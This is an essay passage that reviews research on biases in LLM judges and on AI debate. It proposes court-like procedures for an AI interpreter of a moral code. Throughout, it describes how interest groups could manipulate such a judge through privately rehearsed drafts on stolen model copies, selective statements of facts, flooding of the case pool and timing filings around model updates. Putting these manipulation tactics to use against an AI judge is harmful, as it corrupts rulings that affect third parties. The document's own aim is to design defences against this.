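Training might help more than instructions do. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, started from the idea that a model which argues well will also judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that each one forced a choice between two duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical viewpoint. It then judged its own arguments in pairs, and the training reinforced the kinds of argument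 that won.

They also tried a simpler method, putting four carefully chosen examples of good answers in the model's instructions instead of training it.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
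| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training halved the effect of order on ambiguous dilemmas. It barely reduced the advantage of telling the story first, and it made the model more willing to accept the user's framing. The model also did slightly worse on fables, the only test with a clear right answer. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that a model can become more consistent without judging better.

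The framing figures are far below the 90% that Cheng and colleagues reported for other models, but the levels mean little because the model scored its own answers, and a larger model that rescored them flagged framing at a very different rate. Both models flagged framing more often in the answers given after training.

One explanation they suggest is that a model rewarded for delivering verdicts learns to reach one, and that the user's premise is the easiest starting point. The results with the four examples fit this explanation, since the examples made the model least sensitive to order and most accepting of the user's framing. They also led it to call 32 of 587 clear-cut cases irresolvable, up from 5. The choice of examples mattered. Arbitrary ones also reduced the effect of order, but left the model siding with both narrators 48.8% of the time.

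Even the gain in indifference was narrow. When the model chose the better of two human-written arguments, its choice depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before.

An inspector who tested the interpreter only by swapping the options would have approved of this training. But the training would also have helped the association, by making the interpreter readier to accept its account of the flood barrier.

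The experiment used one small model and trained each version once, although the pattern recurred in two variants of the training. It never rewarded the model for questioning the narrator's account, so the result doesn't rule out training a model to do so.

### Extracting the facts before judging

Another approach is to keep the advocate's prose away from the step that decides. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, built a system called LexGuard for Chinese criminal law. It works in stages:

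- Language models translate the statutes into formal conditions ahead of time, and the system checks these for errors and contradictions.
- One model reads the case as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer. Each lists the facts under fixed types, such as conduct, intent, harm and exceptions, and links every fact to a passage in the text.
- A logic program called a solver works out which statutes apply to those facts. If the two lists conflict, it identifies the conflict and the models go back to the text.

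Chen and colleagues also tested whether predictions change when they should, because a judge that ignored everything would pass any test of whether it ignores irrelevant material. Some of their edits altered a material fact, such as whether the defendant acted intentionally, while others added only irrelevant or misleading material. They compared LexGuard with GPT-5.2, the model it was built on.

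| Test | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score after material changes | 72% | 81% |
| Misleading additions that succeeded | 56% | 50% |
| Predictions left unchanged by such additions | 6% | 26% |
| Correct predictions that stayed correct | 1% | 16% |

LexGuard did better on every measure, but manipulation still worked half the time. The low figures in the last two rows may partly reflect a strict measure, because each prediction is a set of statutes and adding one wrong statute probably counts as a change.

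The solver seems to be essential. On a combined measure of how accurately it picked specific provisions, LexGuard scored 79 with the solver and 61 without it, while the plain model scored 70. Listing facts and arguing over them therefore lowered the score unless the solver checked the result against the rules. Each case took about ten model calls and 107 seconds, and cost roughly eight cents.

An interpreter could use a similar form for disputes about consent, with entries for the length of the notice, who received it and who objected. The words "occupants" and "families" would then never reach the step where the interpreter decides. However, the form would also need an entry for whether the residents consented, which is the question in dispute. Chen and colleagues say their system doesn't yet handle open-textured norms or deliberately ambiguous provisions, and a moral code contains many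 of both. A form also can't recover a fact that the submission left out.

### Narrowing the rules

If open texture causes the trouble, a society could try to reduce it before any case arrives. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five other models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with the rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

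One remedy was to tell every model to interpret the rule in the same way. He and colleagues adapted twelve methods from legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They tested each method on 5,000 conversations for the five most disputed rules. The models usually disagreed most, or close to it, when they had no prescribed method. Many methods reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring humanity's benefit.

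The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model proposed revisions, and a second judged each conversation twelve times under each revision, using a different method of interpretation each time. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and an 11-to-1 split scores about 0.41. For five rules, the average was between 0.27 and 0.41 before revision and between 0.02 and 0.10 afterward.

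Some of this agreement may have come from making the rules less demanding. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the revised rule requires only that they not "promote or condone" it. (One passage in the paper reverses the two versions, but its list of results gives them in this order.) A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so interpreters could disagree about whether it complied with the original rule, but it plainly complies with the revised one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the change didn't consider the shift in meaning substantial, yet a duty to oppose something is stronger than a duty not to support it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule's makers intended.

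In the plant dispute, a revision might define consent as written agreement from everyone at risk. Every interpreter would then reject silence as consent, however the association described it. But a single farmer could also refuse to sign and block a flood barrier that protects thousands of homes. Somebody would have to decide whether that was acceptable, and the association would certainly want a say in drafting the revision.

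These experiments varied the rules and the interpreters but never reworded the conversations, so they did not test whether a narrower rule makes a judge less sensitive to framing. They do show that interpreters can agree more often about the same text, which is closest to repeatability.

### Two debaters before one judge

Suttle and Lillis showed that the more skilful advocate has an advantage before an AI judge. In debate, a method researchers proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, two equally capable advocates argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer.

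Experiments in 2024 gave mixed results, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two of the main ones. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weak gains or none in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem. Some of the benefit in the hidden-passage experiments may therefore have come from debaters supplying evidence rather than from judges checking arguments better. Supplying evidence would still be useful when the association knows about a leak record and the interpreter doesn't, provided the residents' debater can get the record.

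Elasky and colleagues studied what makes debate work when the judge can see everything. In their version, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, an equally strong critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In three of the five combinations of debater and judge they tried, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with consultancy. It made no difference in the other two.

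The critic helped where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two combinations without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the objections instead of checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

A single critique achieved nearly all the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If this holds for moral disputes, one good objection on the farmers' behalf might have provided most of the benefit of a full debate in the flood-barrier case, with less effort. But a critic of computer code can point to an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can check it. The judge can similarly check a claim that the notice went to the wrong address, but not a claim that three months of silence is too little to count as consent.

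The newest evidence suggests that people may benefit from debate more than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

Human judges picked the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Hearing from one consultant didn't improve their accuracy. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The percentages fit a group of about 92 people, which is too small to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. But the improvement after reading a debate was statistically significant, so the debates corrected some false beliefs.

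When no one tried to give the AI judges false beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both judges already got most answers right, so a debate could correct few mistakes but could mislead them on many questions.

All of these experiments had a right answer to check against. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) instead used subjective questions, so nobody could compute the judge's accuracy. It found that AI debaters argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. Two copies of the same model can therefore be unequal advocates. If the model favours the view that silence is consent, the copy assigned to the residents will be less persuasive.

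### Several wordings and several judges

The remaining defence is to ask more than once and combine the answers. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method tested for combining AI judges' answers significantly improved accuracy, even with larger panels.

Discussion sometimes made the judges' answers worse. In AI panels without diverse members, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted the correct one, even though the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which is a reason to build a panel from different models.

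An interpreter could also judge several paraphrases of one submission and combine the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares ways of doing this by how closely the combined scores correlate with human scores on three datasets.

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Only items where over half the versions agree | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
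| The same, but using the average for the rest | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The third method does best, but it discards the items on which the versions disagree, which are probably the hardest. When the average is used for those items, the method loses its advantage over plain averaging on two of the three datasets. An interpreter could also decline to rule when its answers to the paraphrases disagree, though somebody would still have to settle those disputes. The experiment compares only methods of combining versions, so it doesn't show how much any of them improves on a single wording.

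Giving the judge the same text repeatedly would not be a sufficient defence. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a test in which two judges answered ten questions 20 times under each of two equivalent sets of instructions. For several questions, the majority verdict depended on which instructions the judges received. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares the effect of rewording with how often a judge disagrees with itself on identical text. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, but the loss was large enough to matter in practice on only two.

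Repetition fails here because averaging removes only the errors that differ from one version to the next. Suppose version i of a submission receives a score of t + b + eᵢ, where t is the right score, b is a bias that every version shares and eᵢ is random error. The average over n versions is

t + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n.

As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but b stays the same. Repeating one text leaves the effect of its wording in b. Paraphrasing it moves some of that effect into the random errors, where it can cancel out. The effect of choosing which facts to mention remains in b, because every faithful paraphrase mentions the same facts.

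Averaging yes-or-no verdicts can even strengthen a bias. If nine independent verdicts are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. But if the association's selection of facts gives each version a 60% chance of a wrong verdict in the association's favour, the association wins a majority of nine 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Using several models would remove the errors peculiar to each one, but models from several developers share a tendency to side with the narrator.

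Paraphrasing could still be a strong defence against private search. In the earlier calculation, each wording of a weak case had a 10% chance of winning, so 20 drafts had about an 88% chance of producing at least one winner. If the interpreter ruled on nine fresh paraphrases of the association's filing and took the majority verdict, the chance of winning would fall below one in a thousand, provided the paraphrases removed whatever made the draft succeed. This would take about nine times the computation of a single verdict, plus the computation for paraphrasing.

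That calculation assumes the searcher doesn't adapt. The association could paraphrase its drafts in the same way, test them on its own copy, and keep those that still won. Their advantage would then come mostly from which facts they mentioned or left out.

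## Rules for admitting, stating, recording and reopening cases

Rules of procedure might bring in disputes that nobody submitted and facts that nobody mentioned, which paraphrasing a submission can't do. No society has written such rules for an AI moral interpreter, so the procedure below combines published proposals, the practice of existing courts and arbitrators, and some inferences from the evidence.

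| Stage | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Let no case go ahead with one side undefended | European Court practice, adapted |
| | Hear related cases together | Court practice, adapted |
| | Draw some cases at random | Proposal for the US Supreme Court |
| | Pay for advocates for people who can't organise | Inferred |
| Statement of facts | A neutral drafter writes it and all affected sides check it | Arbitration practice, extended |
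| | Let the interpreter rewrite the question | Practice of international courts |
| Judgment | Give many fresh copies different summaries | Proposal in *AGI and Lock-in* |
| | Narrow or withhold the ruling if they disagree | Partly proposed, partly inferred |
| Record | Publish every query with the ruling | Inferred |
| | Document each version of the model | Proposal for US government agencies |
| Precedent | Confine each ruling to similar facts | Court practice |
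| | Review linked rulings together | Inferred |
| Reopening | Rehear a case if a fair restatement flips it | Inferred |

### Admitting cases

It would be better to admit cases like the flood-barrier dispute, and appoint an advocate for any affected group that has none, than to refuse them. The flood-barrier case might have been refused because nobody defended the farmers. In *Foglia*, the European Court refused a dispute in which neither party defended the French tax. But a refusal would leave the river district without an answer, and the association could easily get round a ban by paying one farmer to object and giving him a poor lawyer, so that the dispute looked genuine. If advocates are appointed, the association might set up a friendly residents' group and apply for the funding, so the registrar should choose the advocate's clients by lot from the people at risk.

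Related cases should be admitted together. When the barrier case arrived, the registrar would announce that the interpreter was about to decide whether silence after a public notice counts as consent, and anyone with a dispute about that question could join. The family by the solvent depot could then put its case before any ruling existed. The association would prefer to call the barrier case a dispute about flood defences, which would keep the family out, and then claim two years later that it had been about notices. To prevent this, the rules could stop anyone from citing a ruling as the answer to a question that the registrar had not announced.

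This helps only people who hear about the case and haven't settled. *The Lottery Docket* (Epps and Ortman, 2018) addresses a similar problem at the US Supreme Court, which chooses nearly all of its cases. The Court mostly picks questions on which lower courts disagree, so the justices rarely see how the law works in ordinary disputes. It was then deciding 70 or 80 cases a year, and Epps and Ortman proposed adding 20 to 40 more, drawn at random from the final judgments of the federal appeals courts. The justices would still hear arguments and rule on the merits. Ideally, the draw would include cases in which nobody had petitioned the Court, because leaving them out would make the sample less representative.

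The choice of pool would matter for the interpreter too. In the earlier example of 100 disputes about silence, silence meant agreement in 20, and the association settled 70 of the other 80. If the interpreter drew three cases at random from the remaining 30, there would be a 28% chance that silence meant agreement in all three, as in the flood barrier case. If it drew them from all 100, the chance would be under 1%.

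Drawing from all 100 requires a list of disputes that never reached the interpreter. Public notices provide one. The registrar could draw from the notices themselves and send an investigator to ask the neighbours what their silence had meant. The association can pay a family to drop its claim, but it can't take back a notice it has posted. (The rules would also have to cancel any settlement that forbade the family to answer the investigator.)

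The association could still swamp the pool by posting, say, 900 notices about repainting fences, so that silence was harmless in most of the cases drawn. The registrar could respond by drawing equally from each kind of project, and Epps and Ortman consider weighting their own lottery towards neglected kinds of case. But a registrar who sets weights regains some of the discretion that a lottery removes.

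A cap on the number of cases each organisation may bring would be simpler. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, points out that a journal or patent office can impose one much more easily than a court, because people have a right to go to court. A strict cap would also restrict a charity that files for 50 families, while a chemical company could avoid it by filing through its subsidiaries.

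The paper's design allows a case to be decided later without affecting the right to file or the legal date of filing. Under a rule like this, the association's fortieth case would keep its filing date but be decided after a family's first case. Urgent cases would need an exception, and a party satisfied with the status quo would not mind the wait.

### Stating the facts

A neutral drafter would hear from every affected side, write one account of the facts and send it to all of them for correction. Where they disagreed, the account would give each side's version. The AAA's AI arbitrator lets only the two parties correct its account, but here the farmers could too.

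The residents can't correct an omission they know nothing about, such as the leak at the association's previous plant. So the association should have to sign a declaration that it has disclosed everything relevant. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that when lawyers sign a filing, they already certify that its claims have support. If the declaration proved false, the ruling would lapse. This penalty suits a party that wants a precedent, because the party would lose what it had paid for.

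The drafter's own choices also need checking. Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook 3+ to display applicants' information to the officers who decide on visas. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), the department described the tool as merely a user interface. On that description, how the tool arranged the information was irrelevant, and review narrowed to the officer's final judgment. A drafter who put the double-walled tanks on the first page and the residents' doubts on the ninth could also claim that the arrangement was irrelevant. The record should therefore include the rejected drafts and the parties' corrections.

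The interpreter also needs the power to change the question it is asked, since the association asked only whether silence counts as consent. But this power can do damage. *The Active Vices* (Johnson, 2023) studied the cases that the US Supreme Court chose to hear between 2001 and 2020. In a fifth to a quarter of its cases, the Court now picks among the questions the parties raised or writes its own. Those cases drew more briefs from outside groups and were more often decided by one vote. This was clearest when the justices had added a constitutional question or removed a statutory one.

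Johnson found no sign, based on the number of outside briefs filed before the Court took each case, that the justices had simply intervened in cases that were already divisive, but accepts that the results can't prove causation. In *Citizens United* (2010), the justices themselves asked whether to overrule two precedents that had upheld limits on election communications, although the group bringing the case had earlier dropped its broad constitutional challenge.

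Johnson concludes that the Court should stop targeting particular questions. But if an AI interpreter never changed the question, whoever filed first would control it. A compromise would let the interpreter clarify a question, narrow it or add a condition, such as "if the notice reached everyone at risk", but never widen it. A wider question would need a new announcement so that other people could join.

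### Twenty copies and a rule for disagreement

For high-stakes decisions, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes starting many copies of the original judge and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could advise on which summaries further copies should receive, and then compare their conclusions. According to the paper, this should make judgments much less arbitrary, though some arbitrariness would remain. It also warns that resetting minds like this would be seriously wrong if they were human, and that AI systems might have morally important interests too.

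Suppose the interpreter uses 20 copies, and the drafter arranges the agreed facts in 20 ways. Each copy votes before it hears from the others, because AI judges that were right have sometimes changed their answers during discussion. The interpreter issues a general ruling only if at least 18 copies agree. If the votes are independent, the association's chances are as follows.

| Chance that each copy favours the association | At least 11 of 20 do | At least 18 of 20 do |
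|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 0.02% |
| 80% | over 99% | 21% |
| 95% | over 99% | 92% |

Under a simple majority, a slant that persuades 80% of the copies would win almost every case. Requiring 18 of 20 votes prevents this, but it also blocks most honest claims that only 80% of copies would accept. The 18-vote rule does little about concealment, because 20 copies that have never seen the leak record will still agree.

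When the copies disagree, differences between the summaries they read may explain why. Suppose half read that residents raised no objection, half read that no resident agreed, and only the first group favours the association. The interpreter can show every copy both sentences and ask whether the difference should matter. If they say no, the drafter puts both sentences in the statement and fresh copies vote. If they say yes, the ruling has to explain what the second sentence revealed. Copies that still disagree about silence in general may agree on something narrower, such as that silence is not consent when the notice never arrived.

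A faction that benefits from having no ruling would try to keep the copies from reaching the threshold, which takes only three dissents. If each copy has a 95% chance of rejecting the plant, at least 18 will reject it in 92% of hearings. If the association can confuse the case enough to lower each copy's chance to 85%, at least 18 will reject it in only 40% of hearings.

Somebody has to choose a default for when the interpreter withholds a ruling. For dilemmas that a system can't safely think through, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an option that is "suboptimal but definitely non-catastrophic". That means waiting in the case of the plant, but waiting on the flood barrier could drown people, so the safest choice there might be to build it and offer to move the farmers. The association could start construction early to make its plant the status quo, so the choice of default should ignore any work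 begun after the dispute arose.

### Agreement that hides disagreement

Even a unanimous vote may be misleading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes language models picking one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. This bypasses the arguments through which people normally settle what their words mean, and readers may never learn that the model made a choice.

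Gur-Arieh and colleagues use this idea to criticise He and colleagues' attempts to reduce disagreement between AI judges. When those judges applied a rule about humanity's benefit, they disagreed in 85% of scenarios. The critics take this as a sign that the rule allows several defensible moral positions. They would have been more worried if all the judges had agreed, because people might then have believed that only one reading was correct.

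The vote among 20 copies has this weakness. All 20 might accept silence as consent while half of the code's followers reject it, and the procedure would still record the case as clear. Followers who disagree about consent may also have shared a code only because nobody had made them settle the question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that diplomats sometimes leave a clause vague so that states with different interests can sign it, and that fixing its meaning can break up the coalition.

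However, the residents need to know whether anyone may build the plant. If the interpreter declines to define consent and construction goes ahead, the practical result is the same as if it had accepted the association's reading. The association could also manufacture disagreement by paying scholars to defend whichever reading it needs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one meaning to be useful.

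The interpreter could decide about the plant without defining consent for every future case, and publish the other readings that its copies found defensible. It could also give the same summaries to a panel of followers chosen by lot. If the copies agreed but the panel split, the interpreter would treat the question as open and issue only a narrow ruling. The panel proposal is an inference from the argument about ambiguity, and it would again involve human judges, who have sympathies and limited time.

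If the interpreter stays silent whenever a term is disputed, people who dislike enforcement have a reason to keep the code vague. The association might campaign to leave "serious risk" undefined, knowing that the copies would then rarely reach 18 votes. As He and colleagues explain, lawmakers sometimes choose ambiguous wording on purpose, because each can vote for the reading they prefer. Vague wording can also leave room for circumstances that nobody foresaw.

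Each withheld ruling should therefore go back to the followers as a request to clarify the code. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar content-moderation system, which judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to human policymakers when the verdicts conflict. American courts can go further and strike down a law that is too vague to guide behaviour. Either remedy requires somebody with authority to amend the code, and a society without a ruler would have to create that authority. Whoever amends the code could also weaken it too much, since a rule that demands almost nothing would produce perfect agreement.

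### Logs, private copies and secrecy

The operators should log every query put to the official interpreter in a case, including failed drafts, all 20 summaries and the votes, and publish the log with the ruling. If the interpreter is given the number of drafts a party tried, it can give less weight to the one that succeeded.

A log of queries reveals rehearsal only if an association rehearses on the official system. With a copy, it can test 300 drafts privately and submit one, and the log will show only that one. The log would then mislead an interpreter that relied on it into giving the best of 300 drafts the weight of an honest first attempt. A short list of queries should therefore not count in a party's favour, though a long one can count against it.

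Keeping the model secret would make it harder for interest groups to test drafts in advance, because a draft that wins on a substitute may fail on the real interpreter. But secrecy may not last. If the operators store the interpreter in many places, as *AGI and Lock-in* recommends, there will be more copies to steal. Publishing every summary, vote and ruling would also make a substitute easier to build, by providing data to train it on.

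Secrecy also hurts the residents. General tests of a system often predict poorly how it will treat one person's case, because performance can change with the kind of input. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* therefore argues that people should have enough access to test a system on the inputs relevant to their own claim. *The use of data from information systems in court proceedings* (2026) holds that a fair trial requires both parties to have equal access to information about how an AI system produced or processed evidence. If the model is secret and the association has a stolen copy, only the association knows its weak points.

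Full openness would let independent researchers find those weak points, perhaps before a faction used them, but it would also give every faction an exact copy of the model. Even with equal access, some parties may be better able to use it than others. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) raises the problem of how to stop parties who understand AI from gaining an unfair advantage over those who don't, and giving the residents a model they can't operate would not solve that problem.

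A reasonable compromise is to keep the model private but run an official testing service. Each side would get the same number of tests and a technician's help, and the operators would publish the tests after the ruling. Independent researchers would have wider access. Designers should plan the rest of the procedure as if somebody already has a copy of the model. Cryptographers similarly assume that an enemy knows how a cipher works, and keep only the key secret. The 20 arrangements of the facts would serve as the interpreter's key, and the drafter would generate new ones after submissions closed.

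The association could still generate its own arrangements and look for a draft that wins under nearly all of them. Such a draft would probably win because of its choice of facts, so the main protection would be the other parties' corrections.

Model updates could also let the association time a filing to catch the version it prefers. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US government agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and follow a new public procedure for any update that effectively amends the rule the system applies. The interpreter's operators could check for such a change by running old cases through the new version. If many more verdicts changed than between two runs of the old version, they would treat the update as a change to the moral code. Frequent updates would make stolen copies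 of the model obsolete, but would also make rulings less stable.

### How far a ruling binds

The barrier ruling was useful to the association because it applied to the plant. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) uses an old definition under which a precedent can guide later judges as a rule or as an example. As a rule, the barrier case means that silence is consent. As an example, it means that three months' silence was enough when a public body wanted to protect thousands of homes at some risk to a few farms. Later judges would then have to ask how closely their own case resembled it.

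If the interpreter treated rulings only as examples, the association would try to make its plant look like the barrier. It could post the same number of notices for the same three months and persuade the district council to become a partner. The interpreter therefore needs examples of both allowed and prohibited cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues imagine a system that checks whether a new case is more like one that was allowed or one that was prohibited. If the association had kept every depot out of the collection, the interpreter could compare the plant only with the barrier. The random draws would help fill that gap.

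The interpreter could also wait for several similar rulings before treating any of them as binding. Caputo mentions a doctrine from civil-law countries, *jurisprudence constante*, under which decisions acquire something like binding force only after a long series of similar ones. Suppose the interpreter required five agreeing rulings in cases drawn at random. If silence really meant agreement in a fifth of all disputes and the interpreter judged each case correctly, the chance of all five favouring the association would be about 1 in 3,000. If the association could choose the cases, it could pick five in which silence did mean agreement and win them all. But people would go years without a settled rule while the five rulings accumulated.

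To reduce the effect of order, the interpreter could review linked rulings together. Suppose that, when asked separately, 18 of the 20 copies accept that silence is consent, 19 accept that this would permit the plant, and all 20 reject the plant. These answers conflict. If the interpreter drops the one with the least support, it withdraws the general rule about silence, regardless of the order of the questions. Withdrawing the rule need not undo the decision about the barrier, so the barrier can stay. The association would then fight over which rulings count as linked, so anyone affected by the rulings should be able to propose a link.

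Following these rules takes time. Caputo warns that procedural safeguards accumulate until government is hard to understand and slow to act. A recent revision of a US air-pollution standard took three years to change one number, and officials had to process 700,000 comments. The interpreter could give quick answers in ordinary disputes, where they would bind only the parties, and save the full procedure for rulings meant to guide other people. The association would ask for a quick answer about its plant, so cases about anything dangerous or hard to undo should also go through the full procedure.

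### Reopening a case

The losing side could also search privately for a winning draft. Anyone bound by a ruling could reopen it by finding a restatement of the same facts that changes the verdict. The neutral drafter would first check that the restatement was fair, and the other side could object. The family by the depot could apply to reopen the barrier ruling even though it had no part in that case.

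The standard for reopening a case has to be high enough to exclude luck. Suppose each copy supports a ruling 85% of the time however the drafter words the facts. If one dissenting vote among 20 copies were enough to reopen the case, the loser would succeed 96% of the time on the first try. If the loser needed at least ten dissenting votes, they would succeed by luck about once in 4,000 tries. If a restatement passed this second test, its wording almost certainly affected the votes.

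The association could use the same rule against a decision it disliked, and it can afford a longer search. So a successful restatement should lead only to a new hearing on both versions, with the old ruling in force until the hearing ends. If fresh copies still gave opposite answers to the two versions, the interpreter would narrow or withdraw the ruling. The association could get an unfavourable ruling withdrawn this way, but it could not turn it into a favourable one. Withdrawal may still be enough for a party that benefits from the default.

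The interpreter could prevent some reopenings by testing draft rulings before issuing them. To detect drift in a judge's values, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having limited AI systems look for accurate summaries that would make a less-informed copy of the judge reject a conclusion. The same systems could look for a fair restatement of the case that reverses a draft ruling. Several hundred attempts on behalf of the residents would partly offset the association's 300 drafts.

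### Control of the docket and the facts

This procedure gives the registrar and the drafter a lot of power, so factions would try to influence them. Epps and Ortman report that critics of the US Supreme Court say a small group of specialist lawyers has captured its docket. A lottery makes capture harder, but judges who resented the lottery cases could dismiss them without serious attention. Epps and Ortman think their lottery proposal would fail unless the justices supported it.

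The interpreter's operator might itself be the faction trying to steer it. In an excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall*, Hall, a political economist, praises the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models as thoughtful but says it isn't really a constitution, because Anthropic "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow". An operator that also chose the interpreter's cases, drafted the facts and kept the logs would have the same unchecked power.

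Separate bodies should therefore do these jobs, and each should be able to inspect the others' work. The registrar could use a public source of random numbers for the lottery, and the parties could learn only after filing who would draft the facts.

These measures would push a faction towards methods that people know how to detect. A bribe involves a payment and a witness, while a private search leaves no trace in the official record. Officials could still be corrupted, and slower influence, such as offering drafters well-paid jobs after they leave office, would be harder to catch.

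### Whether any interpreter should have the last word

A more basic objection is that no procedure can make it safe for one interpreter to settle what a moral code means. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* calls the possibility of appeal to a human judge an important safeguard. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that when human institutions fix the meaning of a term, people can usually contest the decision, appeal it or turn to a rival authority. An interpreter with the last word would remove those options, so nobody outside could correct a ruling that a faction had steered.

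But, as Hart argued, somebody needs the power to end disputes. With two rival interpreters, the association could take its case to whichever seemed more likely to favor it. Letting people hear appeals also has risks, since sympathy can sway human judges and the association could lobby them too.

The society could make each decision final while leaving the interpretation behind it open. After a fixed period for appeals, the interpreter's ruling on whether this association may build this plant would stand. Any later case could still raise the question of what consent means, and followers could overturn a reading by amending the code. People could then no longer rely on one permanent answer, which was part of the appeal of a central interpreter. A precedent would also be worth less to the association, which would have less reason to pay for a flood-barrier case.

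The separation works badly when a decision can't be undone. If the association builds the plant and it poisons the groundwater, a better reading of consent ten years later won't help the town. For such projects, the appeal period should end before construction starts and be long enough for the residents to find an advocate and search for their own restatement.
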